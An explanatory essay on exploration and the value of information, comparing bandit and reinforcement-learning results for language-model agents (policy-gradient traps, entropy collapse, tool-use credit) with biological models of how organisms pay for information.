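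Harrison and colleagues show what happens when a seller ignores the future. The seller faces one customer at a time and knows that one of two demand curves is correct. On the first, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p, and on the second it is 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 on the first curve and 1.33 on the second. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50% chance of a sale, so the seller learns nothing from the customer's response about which curve is correct.

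Suppose the seller always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of two-thirds, that price is 1. The seller learns nothing, charges 1 again, and loses 6% or 8% of the possible revenue forever, depending on which curve is correct. Harrison and colleagues prove that a short-sighted seller can also approach this outcome from other starting beliefs. Two modified policies avoid it and keep their total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

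A somewhat longer horizon may not be enough for learning to succeed. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), a series of agents faces the same bandit problem. Each agent sees the data from earlier agents and plans perfectly for its own fixed number of rounds. Whatever that number is, learning can fail in every instance of the problem. Each agent explores as much as is good for itself, which is too little for the group.

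A result by Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, seems to contradict Rothschild's. They measured a policy by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. They considered policies whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds, n, whatever the true payoffs are. In the long run, any such policy must try each inferior option at least about (log n)/I times, where I measures how well one trial distinguishes it from the best option. These trials become rarer over time but never stop. For options that succeed 50% and 60% of the time, I is about 0.020, so every tenfold increase in the number of rounds requires about 113 more trials of the worse option.

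A policy that stops trying an option after a fixed number of trials has a fixed chance of discarding the best one, in which case its loss grows in proportion to n. To keep regret low, the chance of this error must fall as n rises. Each extra trial reduces that chance by a roughly constant factor, so the number of trials has to grow with the logarithm of n.

The results of Rothschild and of Lai and Robbins are consistent because they use different objectives. Rothschild's seller gives later rounds less and less weight, so a small risk of a permanent mistake is acceptable. Lai and Robbins weight every round equally and want low regret for every possible set of payoffs. If later rounds matter a great deal to a developer but its agent plans as though they hardly matter, the agent's permanent switch to B is under-exploration by the developer's standard, caused by a planning horizon that is too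 short.

### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

An agent that plans far ahead can still fail to explore if its initial beliefs are bad enough. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and then plans perfectly. A "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any rule for ever, such as always choosing the same option. This prior gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it.

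While the agent obeys, this threatening world predicts the same observations as the agent's other beliefs, so no observation can count against it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent assigns the threatening world a probability of 91%. The agent then expects at most 0.09 from breaking the rule, because it would earn nothing in the threatening world and at most 1 otherwise. It therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. In a bandit problem, a suitable dogmatic prior can keep an agent on any option with a nonzero expected reward.

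This agent explores the optimal amount given its beliefs. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly and stays wrong only about actions it never takes. The only fault is its false prior belief that one wrong step would end all rewards. If that belief were true, the agent would be right not to take that step.

Leike and Hutter call the constructions behind these priors unnatural, so their theorem shows that such a trap is possible, not that it is common. They also give exceptions. Short-sightedness helps an agent that predicts a sequence, because an agent that cares only about the next reward ignores the threat. The optimal policy also succeeds in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, if the agent's effective planning horizon grows without limit.

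The usual remedy is to add exploration beyond what the agent calculates is optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. With the 91% prior, the agent would disregard the threat in about one draw in eleven, so it would probably soon discover that the threat is false. But extra exploration can also do harm. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, another remedy, sometimes requires actions that the agent considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

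### When the value of looking is too hard to calculate

The agents discussed so far could calculate what an observation was worth to them. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a problem where this is impractical. The agent receives a reward after every action but sees how large it was only if it pays a fee. The fee might pay a person to judge the action, or cover an expensive medical test that the reward depends on.

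In a bandit problem with a known number of rounds, the best strategy is to pay to see rewards up to some point and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't pay enters the next round with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it, so paying cannot have become more worthwhile. The fee also makes worst-case regret over n rounds grow as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when the agent sees every reward for free. Ignoring constant factors, this is 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds.

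Deciding when to stop gathering information is difficult. For options that either succeed or fail, the exact answer requires a calculation over roughly n^(2K) possible states of knowledge, where n is the number of rounds and K is the number of options. With six options and 10,000 rounds, a case Krueger and colleagues simulated, that is about 10^48 states. Real agents therefore need a short cut. The obvious one is to estimate the value of the next observation alone, which gives too low a value, often zero, because a single observation seldom changes which option looks best. An agent that does this stops gathering information too early, like the animal that never takes its first 60% test.

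Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many observations in a row it would take to change which option the agent prefers. The agent pays only if the total fee for these observations is below a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing to the option it currently prefers. In their simulations, this method never quite beat the alternatives, but it was more robust to different fees.

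Shortcuts can also make an agent observe too much. Krueger and colleagues tested another method, which estimates the value of knowing each reward separately, on a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end. It earned higher rewards than the other methods, but it paid for so many observations that it did worse overall. When the fee was high, an agent that never paid did remarkably well on the same task. An agent that can't calculate the value of information may therefore observe too much or too little.

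### Four faults that cause a real shortfall

Four faults can make an agent explore less than the best policy would after accounting for all costs. The table shows how much the animal choosing between A and B can lose from each. Except in the first row, the test is right 80% of the time and has a true cost of 0.05.

| Fault | Why the animal skips a worthwhile test | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Short planning horizon | It prices 60% tests one at a time, at 0.008 each | 0.020 |
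| Wrong prior | It gives A a 95% chance of food when 70% is correct | 0.038 |
| Overestimated cost | It believes the test costs 0.10, and A has a 70% chance of food | 0.038 |
| Underestimated use | It counts one choice when the result will guide two, and A has an 80% chance of food | 0.014 |

In the last row, the animal makes both choices before it finds out whether A has food. The test then has a gross value of 0.032 for each choice, so it is worth making for two choices but not for one. Krueger and colleagues use the same reasoning in one of their methods, which makes the number of observations proportional to the number of episodes left.

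Each fault has an opposite that leads to too much exploration. An agent might underestimate the cost of a test or plan for more rounds than it will get. Whether an agent explores too much or too little depends on where its beliefs, planning horizon and cost estimates came from. In a trained agent, they come largely from training.

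## How training can suppress exploration

Field and Bonsall's organism compares what it can expect if it acts now with what it can expect if it observes first. The algorithms that train most language-model agents never make this comparison. They belong to the *policy-gradient* family, which, like the method used on the file task, makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, each attempt changes the policy's parameters by

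step size × (reward − baseline) × direction that makes the sampled actions more likely

The *baseline* is a reference level, often the average reward, that determines which rewards count as high.

This rule has no term for the value of information. A probe's value affects training only through the difference in reward between attempts with a probe and attempts without one. If an agent probes in 1% of its attempts and trains on groups of eight, about 92% of the groups contain no probe. The difference also depends on how well the agent currently uses what it finds, and it may do this badly early in training.

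### Learning to look and learning to use

An agent gains from exploring only if it can use what it finds, and it has to explore to learn how. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. In the paper's setup, an agent gets one episode to explore an unfamiliar environment and is scored only on its rewards in later episodes there. Early in training, an agent that finds something useful still scores badly because it hasn't learned how to use it. Training then makes that exploration less likely, so the agent gets less practice at using what it finds.

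They tested this in several simulated worlds:

- In a grid world, coloured buses led to unknown destinations, and in one version a map revealed them all. Two standard methods that learned exploring and using together earned no more than an agent that never explored. A third learned more slowly and ended up with the same poor returns.
- In a kitchen, the agent had to find out which ingredient was in each fridge. The best of the standard methods checked the fridges only sometimes, and its returns were 3.8 times lower than those of the remedy described below.
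- In a 3D world, a sign behind a barrier showed which colour of object to collect. The right object earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. The standard methods never learned to read the sign and stayed away from all the objects. This makes sense for an agent that hasn't read the sign, because guessing among three colours would earn −1/3 on average.

The remedy, DREAM, trains exploring and acting separately. Each training environment has a label, and the agent first learns to act well using information extracted from the label, without having to explore for it. A separate exploring policy then learns to gather the same information from the environment, since new environments have no useful label. DREAM read the sign, checked every fridge and learned where all the useful buses went. It also learned to ignore buses that were never useful, but only when training penalised it for keeping irrelevant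 information.

Cost doesn't explain why the standard methods failed, because their training counted only the later episodes and exploring was free. In the grid worlds, DREAM actually paid a penalty of 0.01 for each exploring step, and its results stayed close to the best possible when Liu and colleagues raised this to 0.1. (The penalty is weighed against a measure of information gained, so it isn't directly comparable to a loss of task reward.)

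### What a price adds

A simple model, which is not theirs, shows how a price can make the problem worse. Let x be the chance that an agent explores, q the chance that it uses the finding well, D the benefit when it does, and c the cost of exploring. If B is what the agent earns without exploring, then

average return = B + x(qD − c)

Training moves each variable in the direction that raises the return. The derivative of the return is qD − c with respect to x and xD with respect to q. With D = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the derivative with respect to x is negative while q is below 0.1, so training reduces exploration. As x falls, the derivative with respect to q shrinks too, so training improves q more slowly.

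Whether the agent recovers depends on whether q passes 0.1 before exploration dies out. Suppose each training step changes x and q by 0.1 times the pressure on them, within the limits of 0 and 1:

| Cost of exploring | Starting x | Starting q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | x reaches 0 after 20 steps, with q stuck at about 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | x dips to about 0.06, then both reach 1 after about 95 steps |
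| 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 | both reach 1 after about 66 steps |

Under these rules, exploration dies out whenever the initial values of x and q add up to less than c/D, which is 0.1 here. The agent in the first row ends with a return of B, while an agent that always explored and always used its findings well would get B + 0.45. The first-row agent therefore under-explores even when all costs are counted. The cost of exploring is part of the cause, since the same agent learns to explore when exploring is free.

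This is the strongest case for the biological explanation. An agent with q near zero is like an animal that notices a predator too late to escape, one of Field and Bonsall's cases in which information has no value. Exploring lowers the agent's return at that point. But the agent could learn to use what it finds, whereas the animal's ability to respond is fixed in their model. The theorem explains why training reduces exploration at each step. The agent ends up worse off because it also misses the practice that would have made exploring worthwhile.

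The trap is not necessarily permanent in real policies, which usually represent probabilities in a way that keeps them above zero. If x and q are both represented this way and training follows the exact average pressure, the agent always recovers eventually. But if an agent starts with x at 50% and q at 0.5%, its exploration rate would fall to about one attempt in five million before q reached 10%, which would take far longer than a real training run.

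A small penalty can also steer an agent away from a reward it has never found. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) used a test called DeepSea, in which an agent descends a grid of N rows, moving left or right at each step. It earns a reward of 1 only if it moves right every time, and each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so the full path is worth 0.99. An agent moving at random succeeds about once in 1,000 episodes with 10 rows and once in a billion with 30. Until it succeeds, the only feedback it gets is the penalty for moving right, which gives it a reason to prefer left. Removing the penalty would remove that reason, but the goal would be just as hard to find.

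### The same loop in language-model agents

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loop in language models that must ask questions before they answer. In one task, the model questions a simulated patient and then chooses a diagnosis, and only the diagnosis earns a reward. Training raised the model's accuracy from 41.25% to 61%, but its questions did not become more informative. The trained model also relied less on the patient's answers. When Zou and colleagues replaced every answer with "Unknown", accuracy fell by 10.75 points before training and by only 5.5 points after it.

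They also took fixed sequences of questions and had either the agent or a better reasoner interpret the answers. The correlation between informative questions and higher rewards was much stronger when the better reasoner interpreted the answers. An agent that interprets answers badly therefore gets little reward for asking good questions.

The paper's theorem has nearly the same form as the two-variable model with c set to zero. When both skills are weak, a training step can improve the agent's choice of questions by at most an amount proportional to its skill at using answers. The limit on how much a step can improve that second skill depends on both skills. An agent can therefore stay stuck for a long time even without a price. However, the pressure to explore is then only weak, whereas a price can make it negative.

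Their remedy, AREW, marks each question as informative or not, and each update of the agent's beliefs as moving towards or away from the truth. It then shifts credit towards the steps marked as good. On one preference-guessing task, this raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 80.3%. In theory, the marks help only if they are better than random, but when the researchers flipped half of them at random, the success rate was still 30.3%. The rate also rose and fell irregularly as they flipped more marks, so the exact size of the gain on this task is uncertain.

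Training can penalize exploration even when nobody has set a penalty for it. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a common method that gives every part of an attempt the same credit, based on whether the final answer was right. Under this method, text that calls a tool gets negative credit overall whenever wrong attempts contain more of it per turn than right ones.

Suppose six attempts out of eight succeed, each with two turns and 30 tokens (units of text) of tool calls per turn. The two failures each have four turns and 60 tokens of tool calls per turn, because the agent kept retrying after errors. The tool calls in the successes then receive a total credit of about +294, and those in the failures about −588. On balance, the algorithm discourages tool calls, even though three-quarters of the attempts succeeded and the reward did not penalise calls. But in the run the researchers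 analysed most closely, the agent kept using tools about as often as before, and a growing share of its calls failed.

The same experiments show that using tools can lower an agent's accuracy before it has learned to use them well. Prompting an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model to use tools cut its average accuracy on mathematics from 21.0% to 5.5%, so an algorithm that evaluated tools by this first result would have dropped them. After training with corrected credit, the tool-using model scored 33.2%, compared with 28.3% for a model trained without tools.

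This may also help explain why an agent in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) went from three tool calls per question to one within 50 training steps. The tool searched a database of linked facts and gave almost no feedback in ordinary language, unlike a programming tool that reports the line where an error occurred. The database tool's feedback is presumably harder to learn from, but the drop alone doesn't show that this is why the agent made fewer calls.

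To distinguish this loop from a response to cost alone, researchers could keep the cost of exploring fixed and give the agent useful findings to practise on, as DREAM does in effect. If exploration then rises and its benefits exceed its cost, the agent's poor use of findings was limiting exploration. If the agent uses findings well and still doesn't explore, the findings may not be worth their cost.

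### Committing too early

A policy-gradient algorithm can settle on a poor option by chance, even when trying the better one carries no penalty. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Beyond variance reduction* with two options that always give rewards of 1 and 0. They used *natural policy gradient*, a variant that makes larger changes after unlikely actions, and subtracted a baseline of −1 from each reward. This turns the rewards into 2 and 1. Because both are positive, even the bad option becomes more likely each time the agent picks it.

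With a step size of 0.5 and equal chances at the start, a run of bad picks has this effect:

| Bad picks in a row | Chance that the next pick is good | Chance of a run at least this long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 37% |
| 3 | 9% | 31% |
| 4 | 6% | 28% |
| Unending | Approaches 0 | 24% |

Chung and colleagues ran the problem 100 times at each of three step sizes. The agent settled on the bad option in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

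In this example, any baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem, because a bad pick then counts as a failure. Adding a mediocre option makes the problem harder. Chung and colleagues also tried three options that paid 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the agent with a 0.6% chance of picking the best. Some runs settled on the 0.7 option, even with the baseline that made the updates least noisy, because that baseline could fall below 0.7 and make the mediocre option look like a success. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids this, but setting one deliberately requires knowing roughly what the best options pay.

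Faster learning makes the problem worse. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, studied algorithms that learn only from their own samples, with no outside information about which option is best. They proved that if such an algorithm is certain to reach the best policy, its remaining loss shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. An algorithm that learns faster than that has some chance of never reaching the best policy. Their proof assumes rewards without noise.

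This fault may matter less in current language-model training. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient does reach the best policy if the baseline is the policy's own average reward. GRPO, a widely used method for language models, uses the average reward of a group of attempts as its baseline. That average is only an estimate of the policy's average reward, though, and the guarantee does not cover the other parts of training a large model.

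Under-exploration caused by early commitment can be distinguished from a response to the cost of information. With early commitment, repeated runs at the same cost settle on different options depending on their first few samples, and changing the baseline or the step size changes how often they settle on the wrong one. If cost were the reason, runs should agree much more closely with one another and respond to a change in cost.

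### Losing variety

Reinforcement learning also tends to make a language model's output less varied. Researchers measure variety by *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and zero when it always picks the same one. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms. After about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

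Performance R and entropy H fitted a simple curve, which verl's *Recipe* (2025), the researchers' own summary, gives as

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b differ from case to case. Performance on this curve reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy reaches zero.

Entropy falls because the algorithm mostly reinforces what the model already tends to do. Suppose a model picks one continuation 90% of the time and another 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. If success raises the common one to 95%, entropy falls to 0.29 bits. If success raises the rare one to 15%, entropy rises to 0.61 bits, but this happens less often because the model seldom tries it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which a less varied model finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours.

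Limiting the updates that reduce entropy most can help. With one such method, KL-Cov, a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 45.8 to 52.2, while a 7-billion-parameter model's rose only from 38.6 to 40.6. Making the model choose its words more randomly during training is less effective. According to *STARE* (2026), this delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

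Low entropy itself may not limit performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy, and asks whether entropy directly affects performance. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) describes a different kind of collapse, in which reward dropped suddenly and entropy rose sharply. Suppressing the updates that most increased entropy made those runs more stable, while suppressing those that most reduced it made them collapse sooner. Researchers also disagree about why entropy falls. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists explanations based on the model's architecture, the dynamics of training and limits on the size of updates, and adds its own, that random variation builds up over long runs.

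Losing variety locks in whatever habit an agent already has, as the agent that probed every file shows. It leads to under-exploration only if the agent was already exploring too little when the variety ran out.

The penalty for gathering information is unlikely to explain the general loss of variety, since entropy also falls on mathematics problems that the model solves without looking anything up. A useful test of whether it explains a particular habit would be to change the penalty late in training. An agent that was responding to the penalty should adjust, but one that has lost its variety should carry on as before, because it no longer produces the alternatives it could learn from.

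### The hot stove effect

In the hot stove effect, a learner corrects its overestimates of options but not its underestimates, because it keeps choosing the options it overrates and avoids the ones it underrates. Denrell and March (2001) named the effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and showed that it biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options.

The bias can be large. Suppose a familiar option always gives a reward of 0.5, and a new one gives a reward of 1 in 60% of trials and nothing otherwise. A learner keeps trying the new option until its failures outnumber its successes, then returns to the familiar one for good. Two-thirds of such learners eventually abandon the better option, and 40% do so after a single trial. If the new option gave a reward in only 40% of trials, every learner would eventually be right to abandon it, and would do so after five trials on average.

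Waiting longer before judging reduces the error. A learner that tries the new option 20 times and then drops it if it has failed more often than it has succeeded makes the wrong choice only about 13% of the time. Denrell and March found more generally that slower or less precise learning makes learners more willing to try risky and new things, but also makes them persist longer with options that really are bad.

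Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when a poor impression makes the learner try an option less often rather than abandon it. Most learners that update correctly by Bayes' rule also end up underestimating an option's value.

Even an agent that plans perfectly may give up on the better option after bad luck, as in Rothschild's problem, so giving up is a fault only when the agent stops sooner than the remaining rounds justify. If agents stopped because of bad luck, they should be mainly those whose first trials failed, and a few forced extra trials should bring many of them back without any change in cost. If they stopped because of the cost, they should have stopped after good first trials too, and should stop again once the forced trials end.

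## How training costs differ from fitness costs

Field and Bonsall's result is about organisms and applies to trained agents only by analogy. What an animal finds out during its life corresponds to what an agent finds out during an episode. Natural selection, which shapes how readily animals investigate things, corresponds to the training algorithm.

The analogy between animals and trained agents is weakest in how costs affect the payoff. An animal that burns energy on looking around has less left for raising young, which lowers its fitness whether or not anyone measures the cost. An agent's reward is a formula that somebody wrote, and a cost left out of the formula usually doesn't affect the reward. Selection also acts on whole organisms through the number of their descendants, whereas a training algorithm changes the probabilities of particular actions after a few attempts. A language model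 starts reinforcement learning with habits from text that people wrote, so it may tend to look things up, or not to, before any reward has had an effect.

| | Animal | Agent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The animal | The developer, through computing bills that the reward may leave out |
| Unit of cost | Offspring | Reward, tokens or time |
| Worst outcome | Death | A failed episode, then a reset |
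| Number of tries | One life | Many parallel attempts by copies |
| What happens to learning | Mostly lost at death | Updates stay in weights that later copies share |
| Form of the cost | Upkeep of senses and brain, plus time and danger | Mostly a price per query or step |
| Horizon | Lifespan | Length of the episode, and any discounting |

The most important difference is who pays the cost. Suppose that running a test costs the developer $2 in computing and raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 72%, and that a correct answer is worth $50. The test adds $1 of value on average, which is less than it costs, so the agent should skip it. But if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the test raises the average reward by 0.02, and training will tend to encourage it. Leaving a real cost out of the reward therefore pushes the agent towards too much exploration.

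Resets greatly reduce the expected loss from a dangerous action. Suppose an animal has 200 similar feeding decisions ahead of it, and investigating a noise carries a 1% risk of death. By investigating, it loses two decisions' worth of food on average. If a probe has a 1% risk of crashing an agent's program, and a crash ends the episode, the agent loses on average a hundredth of one episode's reward.

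Much of what an animal spends on information is upkeep. Eyes and nerves use energy whether or not there is anything useful to see, so this cost affects whether it is worth having eyes, but hardly affects whether to take one more look. Field and Bonsall's *c* is the cost of collecting an observation, which is closer to the price an agent pays per query. (Agents have some upkeep too, since the descriptions of their tools permanently take up part of the context window.)

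The benefits of exploring also differ. An animal's discoveries mostly disappear when it dies, unless others have copied them. In training, if one attempt in eight finds a better way of working, the update makes every later copy of the model more likely to use it. That benefit far exceeds the reward from the one attempt, so it justifies more exploration during training than that reward alone would. Deployed agents are more like animals, because if the developer keeps the weights fixed, whatever an agent learns in a session is lost at the end unless it is saved.

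### When the reward does not count exploration

When a training reward depends only on the final answer, the *c* in the theorem is zero, apart from any time that exploring takes away from the task. With *c* at zero, I = −*c* means only that a useless observation is worth nothing. An agent would lose nothing by making such observations and would gain from any useful ones, so the theorem doesn't predict that it will avoid information. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the standard methods that Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues tested failed, since exploring carried no penalty in those tests.

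### Where a cost does enter training

Even so, several common features of training make an agent lose reward when it probes for information. The table gives the reward lost from one probe, assuming that a correct answer earns 1 and a probe takes one step.

| Feature of training | Assumption | Average reward lost to one probe |
|---|---|---|
| Loose step limit | The limit is 20 steps and the task needs 12 | 0 |
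| Tight step limit | The limit is 20 steps and the task needs 11 to 20, all equally likely | 0.10 |
| Mild discounting | Each extra step multiplies the final reward by 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Steep discounting | Each extra step multiplies the final reward by 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Length penalty | 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, with 400 tokens for the probe and for reasoning about it | 0.02 |
| Tool-call penalty | 0.05 per call | 0.05 |

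In the file example, an inspection that settles the question has a gross value of 0.30, so one probe is worth making in every row. But ten probes reduce the reward by about 10% with mild discounting and by 65% with steep discounting. Under the loose limit, the first eight probes don't reduce the reward, but the ninth eliminates it. An agent that can't tell how long its task will take doesn't know which probe will put it over the limit, so it may reasonably stop well before then.

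Some of the experiments described earlier also reduced the agent's reward when it took certain actions. The fixed factor in the file task works like discounting that applies only to probes and code runs. DREAM and DeepSea used small penalties for particular steps.

Discounting can discourage an agent from gathering information even when nobody intends it to, so its effect is easy to overlook. *How we value the future affects our desire to learn* (Moore, Hauser and McCarthy, 2008) discusses the same effect in conservation. A manager can choose an action that is worse now to learn how to manage better later. If the manager discounts the future at a constant rate, this rarely brings much benefit, especially when learning is slow. A gain of 1 that arrives after 100 steps is worth 0.37 now with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, but only 0.006 with a factor of 0.95.

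Physical robots and live users add costs that a simulator lacks. A robot that falls over may break a part, and somebody has to set it upright. A user who has to answer five questions before any work begins may give up. Training with a simulated user removes this cost unless the developer includes it in the reward, so an agent might learn to ask more questions than real users will tolerate.

Conversely, if training penalises inspections more heavily than deployment does, the deployed agent could inspect too little. The training penalty would explain this under-exploration, because the agent learned to inspect at a rate that suited the heavier penalty.

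### Average return and the growth of a lineage

An observation can also be worth a different amount in training than in evolution, even when its cost is the same. Most training maximises average return, whereas a lineage grows by multiplication, so one very bad year can wipe out the gains of several good ones. A lineage that triples in one year and shrinks to a third of its size in the next is back where it started, although its average yearly growth factor is about 1.67.

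Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018), in *The fitness value of information*, measure information by its effect on the long-run growth of a lineage. They define its fitness value as the greatest fitness cost at which natural selection would still favour the ability to get it. They consider risks that affect all individuals at once, such as drought. Predation, by contrast, mostly strikes animals separately, so in a large population luck largely averages out within each generation.

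A longer paper with the same title, *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010), describes an organism that develops into one of two types before it knows what the year will be like. If we call the two kinds of year wet and dry, type 1 has a fitness of 5 in wet years and 1 in dry years, while type 2 has 1 in wet years and 3 in dry years. We assume that wet and dry years are equally likely. A perfect cue would let every individual develop into the right type. In the last row of the table, we assume that using the cue reduces the number of offspring by 30%.

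| Strategy | Wet year | Dry year | Average | Long-run growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All type 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 62.5% type 1, the rest type 2 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Right type every year, cue free | 5 | 3 | 4.00 | 3.87 |
| Right type every year, cue costs 30% | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.80 | 2.71 |

Judged by the average, the organism should always be type 1, but a mixture is better for long-run growth. The most it should give up for the cue is 25% of its offspring by the average and about 36% by long-run growth, so a cue that takes 30% is worth having only if long-run growth is the measure.

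Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues also prove an upper limit. The gain in long-run growth cannot exceed the *mutual information* between the cue and the environment, which is how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the environment. A one-bit cue can therefore at most double the growth factor. The perfect cue here carries one bit and multiplies the growth factor by about 1.56, a gain of 0.65 bits. If the wrong type always died, the gain would reach the limit, whatever the payoffs for the right type.

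Field and Bonsall cite this limit and note that it holds only for long-run lineage growth, whereas they use the reproductive value of an individual. The choice affects how often their theorem applies. Suppose the cue is right only 60% of the time. The chance of a wet year is then at least 40% after either reading, and type 1 has the higher average whenever that chance is above one-third. The cue can't change the choice, so it is worth nothing to an individual and any cost is too much. But a lineage that mixes the two types can raise its long-run growth by about 2% by shifting its mixture a little after each reading, so the cue has some value for the lineage.

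Long-run growth doesn't always favour information more than average return does, however. Suppose the wrong type always dies, and the right type has a fitness of 2 in common years (90%) and 18 in rare ones (10%). A perfect cue doubles average fitness from 1.8 to 3.6, so it would be worth giving up as much as half of all offspring to get it. But the cue raises the long-run growth factor only from 1.8 to 2.49, which would justify giving up at most 28%. Training on average return would therefore favour giving up more for a cue to rare, high-reward conditions than selection for long-run growth would.

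The upper limit also assumes that all individuals receive the same signal. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019) proved in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* that a signal is worth more on average if each cell senses it separately than if all cells share one equally accurate reading. Some cells read it correctly by chance and multiply faster than those that misread it. Suppose there are two equally likely environments, a cell survives only if it matches the current one, and the signal is right 80% of the time. A shared signal can raise long-run growth by at most 21%. If each cell follows its own reading, 80% of cells survive each time, compared with 50% without a signal, so growth rises by 60%.

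Average return is a reasonable target for a language model that answers many separate questions, because failing one doesn't affect the next. It is less suitable for an agent whose gains and losses compound. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) analyses a gamble that is equally likely to add 50% to the stake or take away 40%. If agents stake everything each round, their average wealth grows by 5% a round, but the typical agent loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, an agent that started with 100 would typically have about 0.5 left. Staking a quarter of its wealth each round would typically leave it with about 186.

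*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average over many runs can be a poor objective if what matters is how one deployed agent does over a long time. *Beyond expected value* (2025) proposes an objective that combines average return with long-run growth, estimated from the rewards the agent receives. Under such an objective, the value of information in training would be closer to its value to a lineage.

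### What organisms give up for information

Biologists have mostly used simulations to study what animals lose by gathering information. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) simulated foragers that moved between patches of food and had to decide when to leave each one. Some used a fixed rule that suited the average conditions of the season. Others adjusted their rule after each patch. Learning carried no direct penalty, but it meant extra travel, lost feeding time and the risk of leaving a good patch too soon.

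When food was equally plentiful all season, the fixed rule was already right and learning brought no benefit. Learning helped when food became more plentiful as the season went on, because the learners did most of their sampling early, when there was little to eat anyway, and used the results later. When food became scarcer, the fixed rule did better, because the early sampling took place when feeding time was most valuable. Like a forager before the food arrives, an agent that can earn a reward only at the end of an episode loses nothing by exploring early, as long as it leaves enough steps for the task.

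The simulations also included a forager that judged each patch by how long it took to find food there. When food came in a few large items, this forager did worse than one that left every patch after a fixed time, because it mistook a run of bad luck for a poor patch. Good's theorem covers only agents that respond correctly to what they observe, so it doesn't apply to this forager.

In *The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare*, how much fitness a phage loses by sensing depends on what it gives up to do so. The phages in this model can burst the infected cell to release new viruses, or lie dormant in its DNA and multiply along with it. Phages that sense a chemical signal from earlier infections can detect when few uninfected bacteria are left. The best sensing phages always burst the cell while the signal is weak and always go dormant once it is strong, while the best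 phages without sensing go dormant in about 10% of infections.

Sensing stopped being an advantage once it reduced the burst size by about 17%. If it instead slowed the growth of bacteria carrying dormant phages, it remained an advantage until their growth rate had fallen by about 55%. The same information could therefore justify a percentage loss in growth rate about three times as large as the loss in burst size. These are break-even points in a model, and the paper does not measure how much sensing actually reduces either quantity.

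*Evolution of searching effort for resources* (Forsman and Kivelä, 2021) models how much effort animals evolve to put into searching for things like nest sites or mates. As searching became more costly, the evolutionarily stable effort fell, until the animals chose at random. A larger share of poor options increased searching when its cost was very low and reduced it when the cost was higher. This supports the link between cost and ignorance, but it doesn't show that the animals searched too little. At the evolutionarily stable effort, a mutant that searched more would not spread, because the benefit of its extra searching would not exceed the cost.

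People sometimes seek more information than is worthwhile. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran two experiments with 80 participants in total. In each round, a participant had a 50% chance of winning 20 cents and could pay for early news of the result. Participants knew the news couldn't change the result. The news cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which they paid only if they won. At the highest price, buying it reduced their expected winnings from 10 cents to 7.5.

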